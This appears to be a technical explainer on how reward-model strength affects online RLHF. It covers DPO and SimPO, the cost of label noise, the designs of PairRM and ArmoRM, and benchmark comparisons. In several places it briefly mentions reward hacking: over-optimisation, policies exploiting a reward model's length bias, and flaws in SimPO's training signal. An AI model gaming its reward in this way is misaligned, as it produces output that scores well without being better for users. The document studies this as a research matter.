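# Reward model strength in online RLHF: PairRM, ArmoRM and what a stronger reward model changes

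## Where the reward model enters online preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers apply it after the model has learnt to predict text and imitate good answers. They use comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Human judges are slow and expensive, so a second model, the reward model, usually replaces them. In online preference optimisation, the model being trained, called the policy, learns from its own fresh answers, and the reward model determines which of those answers count as good. If the reward model's judgements are poor, the policy learns the wrong things, or learns the right things weakly. It is not obvious how much this matters in practice.

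### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference optimisation trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a preferred response a and a rejected response b. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the second response.

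To turn such choices into a score, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden quality r, and the chance that a beats b depends only on the difference between the two:

P(a beats b) = σ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If two responses have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is only meaningful relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

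To train a reward model r, developers take a pretrained language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to minimise −log σ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ) over the dataset of preference pairs. The loss is large when the rejected response b scores higher than the preferred response a. A single score per response cannot represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Pairwise preference models such as PairRM avoid this restriction by reading both responses together, while ArmoRM keeps a single final score but builds it from ratings on several named qualities.

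### Optimising against the score

Given a reward model, standard RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x,y) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ),

where the policy writes the responses y, π₀ is its starting checkpoint, and the KL divergence measures how far the output distribution has moved from that checkpoint. The constant β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the penalty is there: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. A policy that strays too far can run into over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

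The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one without changing any weights. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, a method known as rejection sampling. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call this a strong baseline, especially for reasoning tasks.

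Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) optimises the objective directly. At each step, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score, which makes the updates less noisy. PPO then makes better-than-expected answers more likely, and clips each update to limit how far the policy moves. It uses the size of the scores as well as their order, and needs a new score for every sampled answer. Liu and colleagues list PPO's critical dependence on reward model quality first among its limitations.

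### DPO and the labels it needs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective by another route. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution: the best policy is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, the equation expresses the reward through the policy, as β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

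L = −log σ( β · log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) − β · log( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) ) ).

Minimising it raises the probability of a relative to b, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

No reward model appears in that formula. DPO in its original form uses only response pairs that people have already labelled. When the policy itself generates the responses, the new pairs have no labels, so the better response in each pair still has to be chosen. In practice, a reward model nearly always does this.

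*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which proposed a simpler relative of DPO, gives a concrete example of this step. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public collection, the starting model writes five responses at a sampling temperature of 0.8, high enough for them to differ. PairRM then scores the five responses. The highest-scoring one becomes the preferred response, a, the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response, b, and the other three are discarded. Training begins once the pairs for all the prompts are ready.

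Plain DPO uses only which response won, not the scores, so two reward models that agree on the best and worst of the five responses produce identical training data, however different their scores. The reward model also picks which two of the five responses the policy learns from, in addition to labelling which one is better.

### Four training schedules

Schedules differ in how stale the responses are when the policy trains on them and in how often the reward model must evaluate new ones.

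| Schedule | Source of the responses | When a reward model judges them |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | A fixed dataset, often from other models | Before training, if at all; people may have labelled the pairs instead |
| Single-pass on-policy | The starting checkpoint, once | Once, between sampling and training |
| Iterative | The latest checkpoint, at the start of each round | Before every round |
| Fully online | The current policy | At every training step |

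PPO and online DPO both belong in the last row. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a loop that generates several responses, scores them, pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest, applies the DPO loss and repeats. A general language model can replace the purpose-built reward model, as in a variant that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, where the model reads two new responses at each iteration and picks one.

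At least in the cleanest comparison, DPO works better when the responses come from a more recent copy of the model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied only how often the copy that generates responses was updated to match the copy in training. The reward model Athene-RM-8B ranked the samples throughout. The starting model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark described below, was 27.3%. It rose to 53.2% with responses sampled once from the starting checkpoint ("offline" in the paper, single-pass on-policy in the table), to 81.6% with updates every ten steps, and to 83.1% with updates at every step. Updating every ten steps therefore gave nearly all of the gain from fully online training.

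The reward model does not explain all of the gain from online training. The same team saw a smaller gain on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers instead of a reward model. The Math500 score was 53.7% with a single pass and 58.7% with fully online training. Online training is also not always better. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that on school mathematics an online reinforcement learning method slightly trailed the best offline methods at 0.5 billion parameters, at 46 times the cost, but gave the largest gain of any method at 1.5 billion.

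### What a wrong label costs

Suppose the reward model sometimes picks the wrong winner. At the first step of DPO the policy still equals its starting checkpoint, so both logarithms in the loss are zero and every pair carries the same weight. Write g for the update from a correctly labelled pair: a up, b down. Swapping the labels turns g into −g. If random flips hit a share e of the pairs, the average update is

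(1 − e) · g + e · (−g) = (1 − 2e) · g.

Raising a reward model's accuracy from 70% to 90% therefore doubles the share of the signal that remains, from 40% to 80%, while at 50% accuracy no signal remains.

The same algebra also applies after the first step. Let h be the policy's current margin between the right and the wrong response, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The average push is then proportional to σ(−h) − e, which reaches zero when h = log((1 − e) / e). That is about 0.85 at 30% errors and 2.2 at 10%. Random errors therefore slow the policy down and, on average, stop it at a smaller margin.

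More data is a better remedy than a higher learning rate, which restores the size of the average step but amplifies the noise around it. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate e, and shows that the number of pairs needed grows as 1 / (1 − 2e)². Training with 30% errors therefore takes 6.25 times as many pairs as training with clean labels, and 10% errors takes about 1.6 times as many. The proof covers a simplified class of policies, so these ratios are only a rough guide for any particular model.

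Measured losses in win rate follow a different curve. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated an 11-billion-parameter model's preferences as correct, corrupted its labels at controlled rates, and trained a much smaller policy on the results. Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained policy still beat the policy it started from more than half the time. The error rates for real reward models that Gao and colleagues collected from earlier work run from about 21% to 37%, near the range where the losses begin to steepen. On this evidence, improving accuracy from 70% to 90% should help noticeably, though by less than the doubling at the first step suggests.

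Random label flips can also be partly corrected. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts only the pairs whose labels conflict with the model's preferences. With 10–30% of labels flipped, judges preferred the resulting policy to one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones. If each pair i has its own error rate eᵢ, the average update is the mean of (1 − 2eᵢ) · gᵢ. When every pair has the same rate, the update keeps its direction and only shrinks. When the rates differ, the direction changes, and any kind of pair with an error rate above one half contributes an update in the wrong direction. For example, a reward model that always prefers the longer response is 70% accurate on data where the longer response is better 70% of the time. That is the same accuracy as in the random case, but a policy trained on these labels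 learns only to write more, and extra data reinforces this.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that ranking all responses correctly is enough for a reward to improve the policy, even if its values are wrong. Random errors at a rate below 50% make the order less clear without reversing it, but a consistent bias can reverse it for a whole class of responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that standard training does not remove a bias that always runs in the same direction, so reward models can learn one from their own training data. Gao and colleagues found that three types of noise do similar harm at equal rates, but none of the three favoured any feature of the text, so this is little evidence about bias. Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses generally grew longer during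 their online chat runs, which they attributed to the policy exploiting a length bias in the reward model.

### The yardsticks

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which tests the reward model by itself. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response, and the reward model scores a point when it ranks the chosen one higher, so guessing earns 50%. Four sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) count fully towards the total, and a fifth, drawn from older preference datasets, counts half.

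A reward model's measured accuracy depends on the pairs it is tested on. In many RewardBench pairs, one response is worse for a checkable reason, such as a bug in its code, and some of the easy pairs compare a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2023. On older test sets of ordinary human preferences, accuracy reaches only 60–70% because the annotators disagree. Five samples from a single policy are likely to be closer in quality than most RewardBench pairs, so subtracting a RewardBench score from 100% does not give the e used in the calculation above.

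AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test the trained policy. In AlpacaEval 2, the policy answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own. Longer answers tend to win. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detailed answers instead of concise ones. Their correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then sets the length term to zero. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. However, in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length still moved a model's corrected score between 23% and 29%, so a gap of a few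 points between policies trained with different reward models may partly reflect length.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical prompts selected from 200,000 real user queries. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate.

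Both benchmarks replace human readers with a model that has its own preferences, and a policy can score well partly because its reward model has similar ones. The choice of judge can change the score considerably. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, the fully online policy scored 83.1% on AlpacaEval 2 but 60.1% when GPT-4o was the judge.

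## How PairRM and ArmoRM judge a response

### Reading two responses together

PairRM, the reward model that labelled the pairs in the SimPO example, began as a tool for choosing between different language models' answers. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) compared 11 open models on 5,000 prompts. Vicuna gave the best answer more often than any other model, but on only 21% of the prompts, so choosing the best answer for each prompt should beat relying on any single model. Jiang et al. trained PairRanker to make that choice, and PairRM is a later version retrained on different data.

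Most reward models score each response alone. Jiang and colleagues thought this too blunt when all the candidates are fairly good, and pointed out that people also struggle to grade an answer without another one beside it. PairRanker takes the prompt and two answers as one sequence, with a marker at the start of each part. Its backbone is an encoder, a network in which every word can draw on every other word, including those in the rival answer. A small output layer then produces a score for each answer, and the confidence that answer i beats answer j is

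s_ij = (score of i in this pair) − (score of j in this pair).

This resembles the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model, except that an answer's score can change with the answer it is compared against and with the order in which the two appear. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to make the results more consistent, and their full ranking procedure compares every pair in both orders.

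PairRanker learned from labels produced by BARTScore, an automatic measure of how closely an answer matches a reference answer, rather than from human preferences. Its rankings still had a correlation of 0.47 with ChatGPT's, compared with 0.38 for BARTScore itself and 0.41 for the best ranker that scored answers one at a time. This is some evidence that scoring answers jointly helps, although the comparison relies on the rankings of a 2023 chatbot.

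LLM-Blender's *PairRM* followed in late 2023. It uses Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-large encoder and has about 0.4 billion parameters. Its six training datasets include choices between summaries, between web-researched answers and between chatbot replies. LLM-Blender describes all six as human preference data, but the ratings in one of them, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4. PairRM reads up to 412 tokens of each response (roughly 300 English words), up from 128 in the earlier ranker, so it judges longer responses on only part of their text.

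### From pairwise verdicts to a ranking of five

SimPO needs the best and the worst of five responses, while PairRM compares two at a time. Running every pair in both orders takes 5 × 4 = 20 passes and fills a table of confidences. The default method for combining them, MaxLogits, gives response i the total

S_i = sum over all other j of (s_ij − s_ji),

which is its net confidence against the other four.

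Suppose there are three responses, and the net confidence is 2.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.5 for C over A. These preferences form a circle, so counting wins produces a three-way tie. The MaxLogits totals are 1.5 for A, −1.0 for B and −0.5 for C, so A becomes the preferred response and B the rejected one. PairRM can represent circular preferences, but MaxLogits removes them before DPO training by reducing each response to a single total.

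Jiang and colleagues also tried going through the candidates in sequence, keeping the winner each time and comparing it with the next candidate. With five responses, this takes four comparisons instead of ten. But it finds only the best response, so building DPO pairs this way would take a second run to find the worst.

### How accurate PairRM is

PairRM looked strong for its size in its developers' own tests. LLM-Blender reports that PairRM agreed with human judgements from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, 59.0% of the time, compared with 63.9% for GPT-4 and 34.3% for random guessing.

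PairRM did much worse on RewardBench, where Lambert and colleagues measured an overall score of 59.2%, not far above chance. It scored 90.2% on Chat, but only 52.2% on Chat Hard, 49.0% on Reasoning and 40.1% on Safety. Its score of 69.6% on the older preference datasets was helped by training on other parts of some of them.

A Safety score well below 50% suggests that PairRM consistently prefers the wrong kind of answer. The correct choice is a refusal in about two thirds of the Safety pairs, so a model that always preferred the compliant answer would score about 34%, and PairRM is not far above that. The cause is probably PairRM's training data rather than its small size, because an OpenAssistant reward model with the same DeBERTa backbone scored 75.1% on Safety. On Reasoning, where the two responses may differ by one or two tokens of code, the OpenAssistant model scored 34.0%, even lower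 than PairRM, so the backbone may well be the limit there.

For an experiment on general chat prompts, the 90.2% is more relevant than the overall score, and it makes PairRM look far more usable. Even so, it probably overstates how well PairRM would do, since five samples from one policy are harder to tell apart.

### ArmoRM: ratings from a frozen backbone

ArmoRM scores each response separately and builds the score from named ratings. Wang and colleagues started from a Llama-3 8B reward model that several of them had trained earlier with the Bradley-Terry loss. They removed its output layer and froze everything else. This backbone takes a prompt x and a response y and produces a long vector, h(x,y), that encodes the features of the text it has learnt to detect.

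A linear layer turns the vector into 19 predicted ratings:

rᵢ(x,y) = wᵢ · h(x,y), for i = 1 to 19.

Training chooses the weights wᵢ that minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The data comes from eight datasets, with about 585,000 examples and 19 kinds of rating in total. Five kinds are from HelpSteer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), five are from UltraFeedback (including truthfulness and honesty), five concern code, one records whether a response is safe, and three are general quality scores. Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1. No example has all 19, so the loss for each example covers only the ratings it has. Helpfulness appears twice because human annotators rated it in HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated it in UltraFeedback, under different instructions.

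The case for ratings is that preference pairs discard information. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3, although the first difference is much larger.

### The verbosity penalty

Most of the 19 ratings rise with length, so any weighted average of them would favour long responses. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a share of the predicted verbosity from each rating:

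r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity.

Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted rating has zero correlation with predicted verbosity across UltraFeedback. They used Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders. With Pearson correlation, λᵢ would be the slope of a straight line fitted to rating i against verbosity.

For example, if λ is 0.5 for helpfulness, a response rated 0.8 for both helpfulness and verbosity drops to 0.4, while one rated 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.4 for verbosity drops to 0.5. The shorter response now ranks higher, even though its original helpfulness rating was lower.

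The correction is an average over one dataset, UltraFeedback, so it may not hold for a particular prompt or for a policy whose responses have grown longer than those in the dataset. It also treats all of the correlation as bias, although some longer answers are better because they contain more of what the user asked for.

### The gate

The last step combines the adjusted ratings into one score. Fixed weights would be a poor fit, because safety should dominate when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly matters when a student needs help with algebra. ArmoRM uses a gating network, a small neural network that reads the backbone's representation of the prompt and outputs 19 weights gᵢ(x), none negative, which add up to one. The final score is

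R(x,y) = sum over i of gᵢ(x) · r′ᵢ(x,y).

Because the weights cannot be negative, the gate has no way of subtracting verbosity itself, which is why the penalty comes first.

An invented example shows the effect. Response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while response B scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. Both rows use these same ratings, and only the gate changes.

| Prompt | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Score of A | Score of B |
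|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky request | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Maths problem | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

With these ratings, A wins whenever helpfulness gets more than two thirds of the weight. The same response would win for both prompts if the weights were fixed.

Nobody labels the correct gate weights. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, with the backbone and the rating layer frozen, to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss

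−log σ( β · ( R(x,a) − R(x,b) ) ).

The multiplier β starts at 100 and is adjusted during training. The scores need it because the ratings span a range of only about one, so the final scores of two reasonable responses may differ by only a few hundredths. At β = 100, a difference of 0.02 becomes 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. The narrow range does not affect DPO, but it can affect methods that use the size of the scores.

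Substituting the ratings into the final score shows how little ArmoRM changes in the model underneath:

R(x,y) = v(x) · h(x,y), where v(x) = sum over i of gᵢ(x) · ( wᵢ − λᵢ · w_verbosity ).

The original Bradley-Terry model also multiplied its final vector by a set of weights, but it used the same weights for every prompt, whereas ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt. ArmoRM cannot detect a flaw that its frozen backbone does not already represent. Because the backbone was frozen, training took little compute. The linear regression for the ratings ran on a CPU, and the gate needed only one GPU.

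ArmoRM ranks five responses in five passes, and each response's score doesn't depend on the other responses or their order. PairRM has a twentieth as many parameters, but if it compares every pair in both orders, it takes 20 passes, each over two responses. Multiplying parameters by the amount of text read suggests that PairRM uses roughly 40% as much compute as ArmoRM.

### Separating design from size

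PairRM and ArmoRM differ in size, training data and design, so comparing only these two reveals little about which difference matters. Scores for other models on RewardBench help to show this. The scores below, in per cent, come from Wang and colleagues, except PairRM's, which come from Lambert and colleagues.

| RewardBench section | PairRM (DeBERTa, 0.4B) | Bradley-Terry (Llama-3 8B) | Pairwise model (Llama-3 8B) | ArmoRM (Llama-3 8B) | HelpSteer2 model (Nemotron-4 340B) |
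|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 59.2 | 83.6 | 85.7 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Chat | 90.2 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Chat Hard | 52.2 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| Safety | 40.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 49.0 | 86.4 | 94.7 | 97.3 | 93.7 |
| Older datasets | 69.6 | 74.9 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 67.4 |

ArmoRM scores 29.8 points higher than PairRM. The 8B pairwise model, which reads two responses together as PairRM does, scores 26.5 points higher than PairRM. Most of the gap therefore comes from the larger base model and the training data, which leaves 3.3 points for the change from a pairwise design to ArmoRM's. A larger model does not reliably score higher. A Bradley-Terry model built on the 34-billion-parameter Yi scored 81.4%, below the one built on Llama-3 8B, and the 340-billion-parameter model is only 0.3 points ahead of ArmoRM.

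ArmoRM scored 76.8% on Chat Hard and the 8B pairwise model scored 65.8%, a gap that accounts for about three quarters of ArmoRM's overall lead. Many Chat Hard pairs contain a polished answer to a slightly different question and a plainer answer to the right one. On the four adversarial subsets, ArmoRM scored between 66% and 77%, while UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter model, scored between 43% and 53%. Five answers from one policy to the same prompt will seldom differ in whether they address the right question, so ArmoRM's advantage may matter less for labelling DPO pairs than the overall score suggests. On the easier Chat section, the plain Bradley-Terry model beat both of the more elaborate 8B designs.

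Even comparing the three Llama-3 8B models does not isolate the effect of design, because ArmoRM was trained on data beyond that used for its Bradley-Terry backbone. The gate's training set included 80,000 pairs from a collection of step-by-step mathematics solutions, and RewardBench draws its mathematics pairs from the same collection. Some of ArmoRM's 10.9-point gain over the backbone on Reasoning may come from this shared source.

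### A comparison on matched data

A fairer test of design needs ratings and preferences for the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA project. Annotators first rated two responses to each prompt on five qualities, then chose the better one and recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Most tasks had three to five annotators. After discarding cases with wide disagreement or no clear winner, the team had 7,118 pairs.

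The strength of annotators' preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, but the two kinds of judgement are not interchangeable. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time.

The team then trained several kinds of reward model, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The strongest plain Bradley-Terry version multiplies the usual loss by the strength of preference m, from 1 to 3:

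L = −m · log σ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ).

A much better response therefore produces three times the update of a slightly better one, other things being equal.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
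| The same, with the second stage's weight changes extrapolated | 94.1 |
| Pairwise, trained to name the winner | 90.0 |
| Pairwise, trained to write a justification and then name the winner | 88.1 |

These scores leave out the older preference datasets. On the same basis ArmoRM's four section scores average 90.8%.

Regression and Bradley-Terry training reached almost the same accuracy, 93.0% and 92.7%, once the Bradley-Terry model could use the strength of each preference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the annotations. Combining the two methods raised accuracy by about one percentage point, which supports ArmoRM's use of both. But predicting five ratings was slightly worse than predicting helpfulness alone, so splitting a judgement into named qualities did not raise accuracy by itself. If splitting helps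 in ArmoRM, the gate is a plausible reason, since this experiment had no comparable component.

The combined model reduced the scaled Bradley-Terry model's error rate from 7.3% to 6.3%, a cut of about a seventh. ArmoRM reduced the error rate of the Bradley-Terry model it was built on from 16.4% to 11.0%, a cut of a third. The two reductions are not strictly comparable, because models near the top of a benchmark have less room to improve, but the difference is consistent with much of ArmoRM's gain coming from the gate and the extra data.

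The poor pairwise results are only weak evidence against PairRM's design, because NVIDIA's pairwise models generate their judgments as text, while PairRM calculates two scores directly. Also, on Llama-3 8B, the pairwise model beat the Bradley-Terry model by two points.

### Where ArmoRM stands now

ArmoRM ranked highest among the open models in a revised version of Lambert and colleagues' 2024 paper. The SimPO paper later replaced PairRM with it, so "stronger" in that comparison means stronger by mid-2024 standards.

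Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested ArmoRM again in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where it averaged 67.4% across seven benchmarks. Their own 8-billion-parameter model, built on Qwen3, averaged 79.3%, and their smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9%. The smallest model scored lower than ArmoRM on RewardBench (85.2% against 90.4%) and on its successor, RewardBench 2, but higher on the other five. ArmoRM scored 66.5% on RewardBench 2, where guessing earns about 25%. The top model in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) was a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 84.1%.

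Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained the new models, which have no rating layer or gate, with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, on 26 million preference pairs selected from 40 million. People checked an initial set using search engines and other tools. Language models labelled more pairs by following those examples, and reward models trained on the results then filtered the rest automatically. Better data and newer base models more than made up for the simpler design.

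A reward model of roughly PairRM's size can be far more accurate than PairRM was. The smallest Skywork model is only 1.5 times as large, yet it scored 85.2% on RewardBench. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also warn that, among open reward models, raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% did not consistently improve results on the newer tests. PairRM's score of 59.2% is well below that range, but ArmoRM and its Bradley-Terry parent, which differ by 5.4 points, both score within it.

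## Replacing PairRM with ArmoRM in the SimPO experiments

The most direct comparison of PairRM and ArmoRM is in an appendix to the SimPO paper. In July 2024, Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3 training data with ArmoRM instead of PairRM and retrained models with nine preference optimisation methods. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose for all nine, by about seven points on average. The better labels probably caused most of the gain, though its size depends considerably on the training settings and the benchmark used.

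### The SimPO loss

DPO scores a response by how much more likely the policy makes it than the starting checkpoint did. When the policy writes an answer, however, only its own probabilities count, and the two can disagree. After DPO training, Meng and colleagues found that the policy gave the preferred response the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO trains on that average directly:

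L = −log σ( (β/|a|) · log π(a|x) − (β/|b|) · log π(b|x) − γ ),

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses in tokens, β scales the difference between them, and γ is the margin by which the preferred response has to win.

SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length because every extra token lowers the total. Suppose a 100-token response averages −0.5 per token and a 200-token response averages −0.4. The totals are −50 and −80, so the shorter response looks far more likely, although the longer one is more likely per token. If the longer response is the preferred one, a loss based on totals has to raise its probability a lot before its total exceeds the shorter one's, and the policy learns to write longer responses. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy, removing the division cut the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%. Setting γ to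 zero instead cut it to 16.8%.

SimPO also leaves the starting checkpoint out of the loss, which cuts running time by about a fifth but means that no term keeps the policy near that checkpoint. Meng and colleagues rely instead on varied prompts, the model's resistance to forgetting, and a small learning rate, which turns out to matter a lot. They acknowledge that a SimPO policy could in principle exploit flaws in its training signal.

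### Nine methods, two sets of labels

Both rounds of training start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and follow the recipe described earlier. Each round samples five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt in a single pass and keeps the best and worst. PairRM ranks the responses in the first round and ArmoRM in the second.

The other seven methods are mostly variations on DPO. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one, and R-DPO adds a penalty for length. KTO doesn't use pairs and treats each response as either good or bad. RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO combine a comparison of the two responses with training the model to imitate the preferred one. All figures in the table are percentages.

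| Method | AlpacaEval 2 LC, PairRM | AlpacaEval 2 LC, ArmoRM | Change | Arena-Hard, PairRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 31.3 | 37.9 | +6.6 | 26.5 | 28.8 | +2.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9 | 33.9 | +7.0 | 26.2 | 29.3 | +3.1 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | +7.9 | 32.6 | 35.2 | +2.6 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | +11.2 | 30.5 | 36.6 | +6.1 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 34.1 | +5.2 | 28.8 | 30.9 | +2.1 |
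| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | +1.0 | 26.4 | 27.3 | +0.9 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | +9.6 | 25.8 | 28.2 | +2.4 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 48.0 | +6.9 | 33.1 | 35.1 | +2.0 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | +9.0 | 33.8 | 36.5 | +2.7 |

The starting model scored 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 22.3% on Arena-Hard.

For most of these policies, the AlpacaEval 2 score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The difference between two independent scores with that much noise would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so eight of the nine gains are too large to be due to chance in the choice of test questions, but KTO's could be. KTO never compares a response with another response to the same prompt, so a finer ranking within each group of five may help it less, but that is a guess. The standard deviation also leaves out variation between training runs, which may well be larger.

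The Arena-Hard results are less clear. The 95% confidence interval for SimPO with PairRM labels runs from 32.0% to 35.9%, and the ArmoRM result of 36.5% is just above that range. Only IPO's gain would be convincing by itself. All nine results moved in the same direction, which strengthens the evidence, but less than nine separate experiments would, because every method in a round learnt from the same labels. On MT-Bench, a third benchmark with only 80 questions, GPT-4 Turbo rated the SimPO policy 7.0 out of 10 whether it was trained on PairRM or ArmoRM labels.

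Seven of the nine policies wrote shorter answers after the swap, so longer answers do not explain the rise. The exceptions were DPO, whose average answer grew from 1,883 to 2,000 characters, and R-DPO. One would expect shorter answers, because ArmoRM penalizes verbosity.

SimPO improved on the starting model by 18.7 points with PairRM's labels and by 27.7 with ArmoRM's, so the gain with PairRM, the weaker reward model, was about two thirds as large. This fits PairRM's high score on RewardBench's Chat section much better than its poor overall score.

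### Labels against algorithms

For someone using DPO with PairRM labels in 2024, changing the reward model improved results more than changing the algorithm. Switching to ArmoRM labels added 7.9 points to DPO, while switching to SimPO and keeping the PairRM labels added 4.4. DPO with ArmoRM labels also beat SimPO with PairRM labels on both benchmarks. The choice of algorithm still mattered, since the best and worst of the nine algorithms were 17.8 points apart with PairRM labels, but much of that gap comes from methods that few people would choose for chat.

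Meng and colleagues' results only partly support their remark that differences between algorithms shrink as the preference data improves. DPO had trailed SimPO by 2.6 points on raw win rate, but with ArmoRM both reached 47.5%. On Arena-Hard, the spread among DPO, IPO, R-DPO and SimPO fell from 3.3 points to 1.5. On length-controlled win rate, however, SimPO's lead over DPO grew from 4.4 points to 5.5 because SimPO's answers were shorter, and the gap between the best and worst of all nine methods grew to 19.8 points.

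### SimPO's settings changed too

In the second round, Meng and colleagues changed two of SimPO's hyperparameters as well as the labels. They raised β from 2.5 to 10 and γ from 1.4 to 3, but kept the same learning rate, batch size and maximum length. They also mention that a β of 10 can work better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so some of the nine points could come from the new settings.

SimPO gives each pair a weight of σ(γ − βΔ), where Δ is the policy's average log-probability per token on the preferred response minus that on the rejected one. The weight falls to one half when Δ reaches γ/β, which is 0.56 under the old settings and 0.3 under the new ones. It also falls much more steeply under the new settings. At Δ = 0.6, the weight is 0.48 under the old settings but only 0.05 under the new ones.

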